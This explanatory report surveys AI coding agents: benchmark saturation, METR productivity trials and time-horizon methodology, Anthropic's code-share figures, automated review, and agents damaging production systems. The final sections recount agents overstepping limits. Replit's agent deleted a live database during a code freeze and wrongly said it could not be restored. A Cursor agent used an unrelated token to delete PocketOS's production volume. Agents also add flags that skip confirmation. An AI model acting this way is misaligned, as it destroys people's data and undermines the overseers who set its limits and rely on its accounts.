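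The study is good evidence that a test score of 60% does not mean an agent can finish 60% of a project's issues. It is weaker evidence that acceptance is rising more slowly than test scores. The difference was about 10 points a year, but it was not significant at the usual 5% level and shrank when METR included only the best model of each period. The study also cannot show how the models of late 2026 would do, since they are more than a year newer than the ones it covers.

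### SWE-bench reaches its ceiling

Meanwhile, the test scores have stopped being informative. Anthropic says models took two years to saturate SWE-bench, meaning they now score close to the maximum.

The maximum score is below 100% because some of the tasks are faulty. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that 5% to 10% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (25 to 50 tasks) have errors. Two models that score 93% and 95% differ by ten tasks, fewer than the estimated number of faulty ones, so the difference is weak evidence of which is better at programming.

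OpenAI traces such faults to how the tasks were created. People wrote the issues and pull requests for each other, often after long discussions, and wrote the tests to check one particular solution, so some tests reject valid patches. METR also checked for wrongly rejected patches by showing its maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests. It found a valid solution among them for only one of 27 issues, so in its sample the tests were far more often too lenient than too strict.

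On a test without a maximum score, results can keep rising as models improve. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible without changing the results. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speedup depends on how slow the original program was, so a 52-fold gain on this test would not carry over to real training. The comparisons between models and with people are still fair.

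This test still gives the agent a clear goal and a way to measure success, which work at a company often lacks. Anthropic therefore also tracks how often Claude Code succeeds at its employees' most open-ended tasks without needing correction. The rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judges whether a session succeeded, so the figure is less independent than a test or a maintainer's decision. Other researchers measure the length of the tasks that agents can complete.

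### Are developers faster with agents?

An agent can solve a problem and still slow its user down, because the user has to explain the task, wait, and check or repair the result. METR measured AI's effect on task time in a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly assigned each one to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%).

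That result is now history. The developers used the tools of early 2025, before agents such as Claude Code and Codex had spread widely among them. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. An update by METR (2026), published in February, gives these estimates:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
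|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero, so on their own they do not prove that AI saved time. But METR believes that developers in early 2026 were faster with AI than its first trial suggested, and that the second trial probably underestimates the gain.

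The main reason is that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because the trial would have forbidden AI for half of their tasks. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours by hand. AI makes no difference to eight of them but cuts the other two to 2 hours each, reducing the total from 100 hours to 84, a saving of 16%. If the developer submits only the eight tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial measures no saving.

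The study had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. One developer did not finish any of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they could not say how much time a task had taken. This last problem grows with autonomy, because the longer an agent works alone, the less its running time corresponds to the time a person spends.

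*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reanalyses the data and finds speedups from 5% to 25%, depending on the tasks and developers. One calculation gives an overall speedup of 20%, but its author chose assumptions that favour high values to see how much selection could matter. The data are compatible with either a modest gain or a considerably larger one. METR is redesigning the study, and one option is to give every developer the same fixed tasks so that nobody can withhold tasks.

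### Who writes the code at Anthropic

Anthropic's own figures, from the stock market listing prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in October 2026, are much more dramatic. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September. From July to September, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

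In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* judged that forecast wrong even if it referred only to Anthropic. The company did reach 90%, but later than Amodei had predicted.

The meaning of the share depends on what is counted. In May 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 80% of the lines merged into its codebase to Claude, up from a few percent before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Its leaders were already citing 90% or more because they included scripts and experimental code. Montoro notes that the prospectus does not define a contribution or specify how much of Claude's code is used without human edits.

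The 45-fold increase raises a similar question. For the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had reported that engineers merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. If both figures measure the same thing, output per engineer grew more than fivefold in a single quarter. That may be true, since more agents were working and for longer, but a change in what the company counts could explain part of the increase.

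Neither figure measures autonomy, because an agent can write 100% of the code with very different amounts of supervision. In the earlier example of the wrong yen price, a developer could tell the agent exactly which line to change, watch it make the edit and approve each command. Or an automation could pass the issue to the agent, with nobody looking until the pull request is ready. Anthropic says that its engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line, which could describe either arrangement.

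A closer measure comes from September 2026, when Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the research and development work on its AI models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). The two percentages cover different kinds of work, but the difference is consistent with Claude writing nearly all of Anthropic's code while people still direct most of the research.

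The figures do not measure value either. An agent that writes 300 lines where 100 would do has tripled its output and made the code harder to maintain. Anthropic called the earlier figure of 8 times "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 survey of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

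Faster coding also speeds up only part of an engineer's work. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall effect. If a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Suppose an engineer used to spend half of her time writing code and now gets it written 45 times as fast. Overall, she works about 1.96 times as fast (1 / (0.5 + 0.5/45)). Even if the code appeared instantly, she could not do more than twice as much, because planning, meetings and review would still take as long as before.

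This calculation leaves out work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. They were useful, but Anthropic would hardly have paid an engineer to spend four years on them, so the time saved overstates their value to the company.

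### Too much code to review

As agents write more code, people have more to read. GitHub recorded about one billion commits in 2025. By the middle of 2026 it was recording 275 million a week, about 14 times the 2025 average. Agents did not make all of these commits, and METR's February update puts Claude Code's share of commits at roughly 4%. But Anthropic reports that agents now work on more than twice as large a proportion of GitHub's projects as they did in late 2025, and it attributes the strain on GitHub's systems to the surge in code production.

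Companies have noticed this in code review. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes review as a bottleneck and says that many pull requests get only a quick skim. This weakens the approval step that the Copilot workflow depends on, because a required second reviewer can click "approve" without reading the code.

Open-source projects have less room to adapt, since volunteers do much of the reviewing. The many abandoned pull requests in Ehsani and colleagues' sample are consistent with maintainers receiving more than they can handle, but maintainers may also have ignored changes that nobody wanted. An unwanted pull request takes time to review even when the code is correct, while the sender may have spent only a minute writing the agent's instruction.

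The AI companies' answer is that agents can review code as well. Anthropic runs its own review agents on nearly every pull request in the company. Anthropic's *Code Review* explains how the product works:

1. Several agents read the change and the surrounding code at the same time, each looking for a different kind of problem.
2. A further step checks each suspected problem against what the code actually does, in order to remove false alarms.
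3. The software merges duplicates, ranks the findings by severity and posts them as comments on the lines concerned.

For the yen fix, such a reviewer might point out that the new code still mishandles the Korean won, which has no cents either. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25. A company with 100 pull requests a day would pay $1,500 to $2,500 a day to review each one once, and more if it repeated the review after every revision.

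The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced the system, but these figures don't show how many of the comments prevented a failure. To assess whether reviews could prevent failures, Anthropic went back to the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai, all of which human engineers had missed. It estimated that an automatic review of every change would have caught about a third of them before release.

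A reviewing agent may also miss the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the code, particularly if both run on the same model and misread the issue in the same way. If the employee had described the pricing error poorly, the reviewing agent could approve a fix that she did not want. Tests do not solve this if an agent also wrote them.

Anthropic leaves merge decisions to people. Its review agents cannot approve a pull request, and their findings do not block one. A company that wants stricter rules can write a script that reads the number of serious findings and stops the merge if there are any.

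## How long a task agents can finish: measurements from March 2025 to November 2026

A time horizon expresses an agent's ability as an amount of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a statistical model predicts a 50% chance that the agent will succeed. A company cannot tell how large a job it can hand to an agent from the share of tasks the agent solves on a test such as SWE-bench.

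Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and other METR researchers introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best agents had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. By November 2026 the longest horizon was about a working week, although the longer estimates are based on weaker measurements.

### How METR measures a horizon

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR turns them into a horizon in five steps:

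1. Human experts attempt each task as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. For two successes, in 2 hours and 8 hours, the result is 4 hours.
2. The agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. Software and human reviewers look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets the scoring program to record a success without doing the task.
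4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
5. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the time at which it crosses 80%.

The curve is logistic. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time. METR fits α and β to each agent's results. The slope β determines how much the chance of success drops each time the task doubles in length. At 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon *h* satisfies log₂ *h* = α/β. The horizon for any other success rate is then

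t = h / 2^(ln(p / (1 − p)) / β).

Take a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. For a success rate of 80%, ln(0.8/0.2) is about 1.39, and dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings. The 80% horizon is therefore 16 / 2^2.31, or about 3.2 hours. The same curve gives these predictions:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% |
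| 8 hours | 65% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 35% |
| 64 hours | 23% |

The compounding-error formula, which assumes the same risk of failure in every hour, would give a success rate of only 6% at 64 hours. A slower decline makes sense if tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, because some long tasks would then be easy for the agent. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons can also be wider than in this example. In February 2026, METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50% and about one hour at 80%.

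An agent with a 50% success rate can succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs on a task, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Running an agent again is therefore less useful than one would expect from a 50% success rate.

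### Task difficulty and running time

The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, so a 16-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work by itself for 16 hours, though people often read it that way. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent four times as fast as a human expert would finish a 16-hour task in 4 hours, but another agent could run for three days on the same task and still fail. Researchers use usage records to study how long agents run in practice.

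A horizon also does not measure how long a company can safely leave an agent alone, which depends on what actions the agent can take and how much harm a mistake would do.

METR's human times come from skilled professionals who are new to the task, much like a new hire or a freelance contractor. If the online shop's engineer could correct the yen prices in ten minutes because she wrote the order page, but a contractor would need two hours to find the right file, METR's method would count this as a two-hour task. An agent with an eight-hour horizon may therefore be unable to do what an experienced employee does in a day.

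A large amount of work is also not necessarily a long task. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or agents could divide them up. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones.

### From 50 minutes to 12 hours

According to the March 2025 paper, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, it becomes 3.3 times as long in a year.

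In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of those 31. The times for the rest were estimates.

The table shows how the horizon grew under the new version. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

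| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The change of tasks also shortened the doubling time for models released since 2023, from 165 days to 131. This was partly because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR had not tested the earliest models on the new tasks and reused their old estimates.

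Claude Opus 4.6 was close to the limit of what the suite could measure. METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than the length at which an agent succeeds half the time to estimate that length. According to Cotra, the suite had 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Because there were so few tasks it could not solve, curves that cross 50% at very different lengths fit the results almost equally well. Cotra saw the results on the long tasks as evidence of rapid progress, though she did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

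Small choices in the analysis also mattered more now. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported correcting a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

Cotra points out that several people can't usefully share a one-hour debugging job, since each step depends on the last. A month-long software project, however, can usually be split into pieces that people work on at the same time. If agents can reliably finish 80-hour pieces, a group of them might complete much larger projects, with some agents dividing up the work for others.

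Cotra doubts that splitting up long projects will fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. But splitting still weakens the link between a task's length and its difficulty. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring how long a large team of people would need, since dividing a project among them shortens only the parts they can do at the same time.

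### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports new results on publicly available models' abilities relevant to AI research and development. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes two additions to the task suite: tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and tasks that are more open-ended.

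Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months, according to the same report. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year.

If a working week is 40 hours, the result falls between two forecasts by Cotra. In January 2026 her median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. In March, after seeing the estimate for Opus 4.6, she guessed more than 100 hours on tasks like those in METR's suite. She had also expected METR to have trouble creating tasks long enough to measure this.

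The new tasks can measure longer horizons, but Faisal reports that the human times behind them are mostly estimates. The cost of timing people probably explains much of this. Four attempts at a single 40-hour task take up to 160 hours of skilled work, and METR gets a usable time only from the attempts that succeed. A horizon of a working week is therefore a rougher figure than the 50-minute horizon of March 2025, when people could attempt most of the tasks in a few hours.

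### Judgment without quick feedback

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. This has worked well for programming and mathematics, where software can check an answer immediately. It is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

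METR's November report included two tests of this kind of work. In the first, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Designing an evaluation means deciding what is worth measuring and anticipating how a result could mislead, and no scoring program can check either. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In the second test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

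On the first task, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These ratings measure progress more finely than the number of usable designs, which was still zero.

The evidence is limited because there were only a few judgment tasks. They concerned AI research, so they do not show how well an agent would judge a supplier's offer or a customer's complaint. The scores for the designs also depend on what METR's own staff find useful, and another research group might have used some of the designs METR rejected. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the report, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

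An agent gets no failed test or error message when it designs a poor evaluation or chooses a poor supplier. This makes autonomy difficult because someone has to notice the problem, and with little supervision that may happen only after the agent has spent another week building on it.

### Errors in the human times

A horizon can't be more accurate than the human task times used to calculate it. Nguyen and Fithian report that for 29% of the 228 tasks, METR could not obtain valid human measurements and used an expert's estimate instead. The measured times typically come from only about four attempts per task.

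ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. The analysis found that:

- Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation.
- The horizons' confidence intervals became 14% wider.
- An error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
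- Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

Failed attempts matter because METR takes the geometric mean of only the successful times. Suppose four engineers attempt a task, two succeed in 2 and 8 hours, and the other two give up after 10 hours. METR records 4 hours, although a typical engineer would need longer. If METR recorded a longer time, an agent that solves the task would get credit for completing a longer task.

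METR thinks another bias probably makes its times too long, because the people it pays know less about a task's background than someone who does such work every day. The two biases work in opposite directions, but nobody has shown that they cancel out.

The doubling time is stable because multiplying every human time by the same factor does not change the growth rate. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon is also twice what it should be. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have assigned stronger experts to the harder tasks, which could cause such an error, but the available data could not test this.

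Nguyen and Fithian examine a different assumption behind METR's curve, that each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds the same amount of difficulty for an agent. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relationship from the data instead, difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost steadily outside that range. An agent therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

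The flat stretch mostly affects models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of their revised estimates lie outside METR's confidence intervals. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each model's ability directly and rescaled it, the results almost matched METR's published series. The flat stretch therefore has little effect on the recent estimates. But it shows that nobody can assume a steady relationship for tasks of 40 or 100 hours, and the estimated human times in the new suite make this harder to check.

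Forecasts are even less well supported. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four statistical models to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. All four fit about equally well and give similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differ widely. METR defends its exponential trend on the grounds that it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and that growth has shown no sign of slowing. These are good reasons to describe past progress as exponential, but they are compatible with several kinds of future growth.

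### Clean tests and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Real work often has neither. The person assigning it may leave out something important, a colleague may have to agree, or nobody may know what a good result looks like until they see one. METR acknowledges this, and its original research found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Agents also scored substantially lower when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests, as in METR's study of project maintainers.

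Two companies' records show the size of the gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents affect the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. If success falls with task length as it does in METR's tests, the 50% horizon for this work is around two hours, compared with a working week on METR's suite.

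Results varied greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference (running a trained model). Inference code can be tested, at least for speed and correct output, so a lack of checkable answers cannot fully explain the difference.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares data from OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's trend. He estimates that the horizon for real work at an 80% success rate is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long for OpenAI, or roughly nine hours, and 41 times as long for Google, or roughly six hours.

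The longer figures in these ratios are estimates of the time horizon METR might find, converted from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The comparison is also very sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete, for example because the agent lacks access to a necessary file.

For example, the hypothetical agent with a 16-hour horizon has an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours. If 15% of tasks of every length are impossible, the agent has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall, so its 80% horizon falls to 39 minutes. If 19% are impossible, it falls to about 6 minutes. The agent is no less capable, but a company that gives it such tasks will see the failures on impossible tasks as well as the others.

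Part of Naam's gap may therefore come from missing access and unclear requests rather than weak models. A company can fix missing access itself, but it has to wait for better models to overcome a lack of ability. Either way, the benchmark figure is still a poor guide to ordinary work.

METR argued in 2025 that even a tenfold error in its absolute figures would change the date at which agents reach a given horizon by only about two years. On this view, real work lags behind the benchmark by a fixed period. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at seven months each but only a year at 3.6 months each.

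That argument depends on the gap staying the same size, and Naam says it is growing. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations. Four months is a short period, and employees may have given agents harder tasks as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress. The disagreement will be easier to settle if companies publish results for the same internal tasks over time.

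Epoch AI tested models on real work without relying on a company's account of its own models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of its capabilities index. Like METR's judgment tests, this is evidence from one organisation.

Outside programming, how long a task takes a human may not be a good guide to how difficult it is for an agent. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, but with very different absolute horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time poorly predicted agents' success on video-understanding tasks, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found a similar result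 across a broad range of economic tasks. A one-week horizon in software therefore can't be used to reliably estimate the horizon for bookkeeping or purchasing.

### The reliability that payments and databases need

A 50% success rate can be useful in programming. If an agent has an even chance of completing a week's work in a few hours, a developer can let it try and discard the result if it fails, losing the time spent checking it.

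The same rate would be too low for refunds. A shop whose agent handled 1,000 refunds a day would have 200 failures at 80% success, 10 at 99%, and one at 99.9%. Not all of these would lose money. A horizon counts an agent that stops to ask a clerk as a failure, because it didn't finish the task by itself, and counts one that pays the wrong customer the same way. A business therefore needs to know the rate of harmful errors separately.

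Refunds are also short tasks, and an agent succeeds more than half the time on tasks shorter than its 50% horizon. But success can be nearly certain only on very short tasks. For the hypothetical agent with a 16-hour horizon, the formula gives a 99% horizon of less than 5 minutes and a 99.9% horizon of about 20 seconds.

Those two figures illustrate how quickly the curve falls, but they are not measurements. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result, as they do for scores near the top of SWE-bench.

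The curve is also least dependable at the extremes. It has only two parameters, so it cannot fit an agent's easiest and hardest tasks separately (METR, 2026). If an agent improves only on hard tasks, its curve can flatten, which shortens its 80% horizon even though the agent has become no worse at any task. METR still expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, because the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar.

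A business can get better evidence by testing the exact task it wants to hand over. Agents often succeed or fail consistently on a given task, so a few hundred trial refunds would expose many of the regular problems. They would be less likely to expose a rare one, such as a customer who requests the same refund from two email addresses. If an agent completes 300 independent trials without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level.

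Database changes add another difficulty because a single error can affect every record. An agent that correctly updates a shop's million customer addresses on 99 days and overwrites them all on the hundredth has a 99% success rate. The shop then loses some hours of work, or all the addresses if it has no recent backup.

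## July 2025 to late 2026: agents change production databases and servers

An agent often changes a company's live systems with the same commands it would use on a test copy. Developers call the live systems and data that real users depend on *production*, and a mistake there can erase a business's records or stop it from taking orders. Since July 2025, developers and companies have publicly reported a series of such mistakes by agents. In the best-documented cases, the task was routine and the agent's credential allowed far more than the task needed.

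### How an agent reaches live data

A database usually runs as a separate program, often on another computer, so an agent needs an address and a password to use it. Developers put both into one line of text, called a connection string:

```
postgresql://shop_app:PASSWORD@db.example.com:5432/shop
```

Here `shop_app` is the user name, `db.example.com` is the computer and `shop` is the database. An agent that can run commands and read this line can do anything in the database that `shop_app` is allowed to do, including deleting tables if that user has permission.

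A cloud key gives access to the service that hosts the database, and its holder may be able to create and delete whole servers and disks. Deleting a disk also deletes the database stored on it. Permissions inside the database can't prevent this because the command doesn't go through the database program.

Agents also reach production through infrastructure tools such as Terraform. A developer lists the servers, networks and databases a project needs in text files. Terraform compares the list with its state file, a record of what it already manages, and uses a cloud key to create, change or delete whatever is needed to match the list. The command `terraform destroy` does not name specific resources, so it deletes everything in whichever state file Terraform has loaded.

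### One command, two databases

Suppose the online shop's engineer asks an agent to add a phone number to the customer records. The test database is in a muddle after several attempts, so the agent decides to start again and runs this command:

```
npx prisma migrate reset --force
```

Prisma is a tool for managing the structure of databases. Its reset command deletes all the data and rebuilds the tables, and `--force` skips the confirmation question. Prisma gets the address from an environment variable, a named setting that programs read when they start. Developers often keep such settings in a file called `.env`. On most days the shop's file contains this line:

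```
DATABASE_URL="postgresql://dev:PASSWORD@localhost:5432/shop_test"
```

The reset then empties a practice database on the engineer's own computer, and nobody loses anything. But suppose the engineer was investigating a customer's complaint the evening before and forgot to change the line back:

```
DATABASE_URL="postgresql://admin:PASSWORD@db.example.com:5432/shop"
```

Now the same command deletes every customer and order. A clerk or engineer who reads only the command before approving it cannot tell the two cases apart.

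Developers have reported real cases of this mistake. cc-safe-setup, a collection of safety scripts for Claude Code, cites one in which Claude loaded a `.env` file with a production address and ran tests that wiped the database. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, describes another in which a request to add one field ended with 87 deleted tables, again because `.env` pointed at production.

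Madden, who leads the engineering team behind Prisma, partly blames the tools' error messages. When a command needs confirmation and nobody is there to give it, the command stops with an error that often names the option that skips the check, such as `--accept-data-loss`. An agent trying to make the command succeed may add that option. Since version 6.15, Prisma has refused the most destructive commands from agents it detects until a person consents, and Prisma 8 has no reset command. The shop's accident therefore requires an older version of Prisma or a similar command in another tool, such as `rails db:reset`.

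### Replit and Amazon, 2025

Replit is a service where people build apps by describing them to an agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an app around a database of business contacts. Although he had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. danilchenko.dev's *AI Agent Guardrails That Work* counts this as the first of four production wipes in ten months.

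The freeze was only a written instruction, and the agent was developing the app on the same database as the live version. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but Replit's rollback function worked when he tried it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases.

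Responsibility is harder to assign in a case at Amazon. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, in December 2025. The agent decided to delete and recreate the environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon blamed user error, saying an engineer's role had broader permissions than intended. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, and that the event affected only a service for tracking cloud costs, in one region.

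The two accounts are compatible, because Amazon could blame the permissions without denying what the agent did. The newspaper's account does not show that a stronger model would have prevented the outage.

### A server migration, early 2026

Alexey Grigorev, founder of AI Shipping Labs, lost 2.5 years of production data while using Claude Code for a routine server migration, according to gentic.news' *Claude Code Wipes 2.5 Years of Production Data*. By Grigorev's account, he was adding a new website to cloud infrastructure that already ran an older one. The Terraform state file was on his previous computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and created duplicates. After he supplied the file, the agent ran `terraform destroy` to clean up. The file also covered the older website, so Terraform deleted that site's servers, its database and the database's snapshots.

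AWS support found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored the database about a day later. Ferreira criticises Grigorev in *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* for failing to limit the agent's permissions in production. Ferreira adds that Claude, like a junior administrator, lacked the context to understand what the second website meant.

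### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database in about nine seconds. The company's founder described the deletion in a public statement (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*), and its hosting company, Railway, published a reply (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

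The events ran as follows:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a rehearsal copy of the system, and found that a credential did not match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a disk at Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for a credential and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses.
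4. It sent Railway a single request, `volumeDelete`, with the identifier of a volume.
5. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume at once. The volume held the production database.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Crane calls this a confession. The explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model writes it afterwards, as it writes any other text. The request and the token are better evidence, and Railway confirms both.

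The project's rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless a user requested them. Crane concludes that such rules only advise the model, and that the systems carrying out the request must provide the protection. Railway's API lacked one such protection. A volume deleted through the dashboard could be recovered for 48 hours, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately.

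Railway already knew about this difference. Eleven days earlier, *PostgresSQL Volume lost*, a post on its support forum, described how a customer trying to resolve a conflict between two volumes had used the same request and deleted the wrong one. In the related thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee answered that such deletions were permanent. The customer wrote "I deleted" and mentioned no agent, so this safeguard would also have helped people working without agents.

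Crane and Railway disagree on two points. Crane wrote that every Railway token gives full access. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also offered tokens limited to a workspace or a single project, but this choice wasn't obvious when creating a token, and PocketOS had the broadest kind. Crane also wrote that the backups were gone because Railway stored them in the volume itself, and Railway's documentation did say that wiping a volume deletes all backups. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable.

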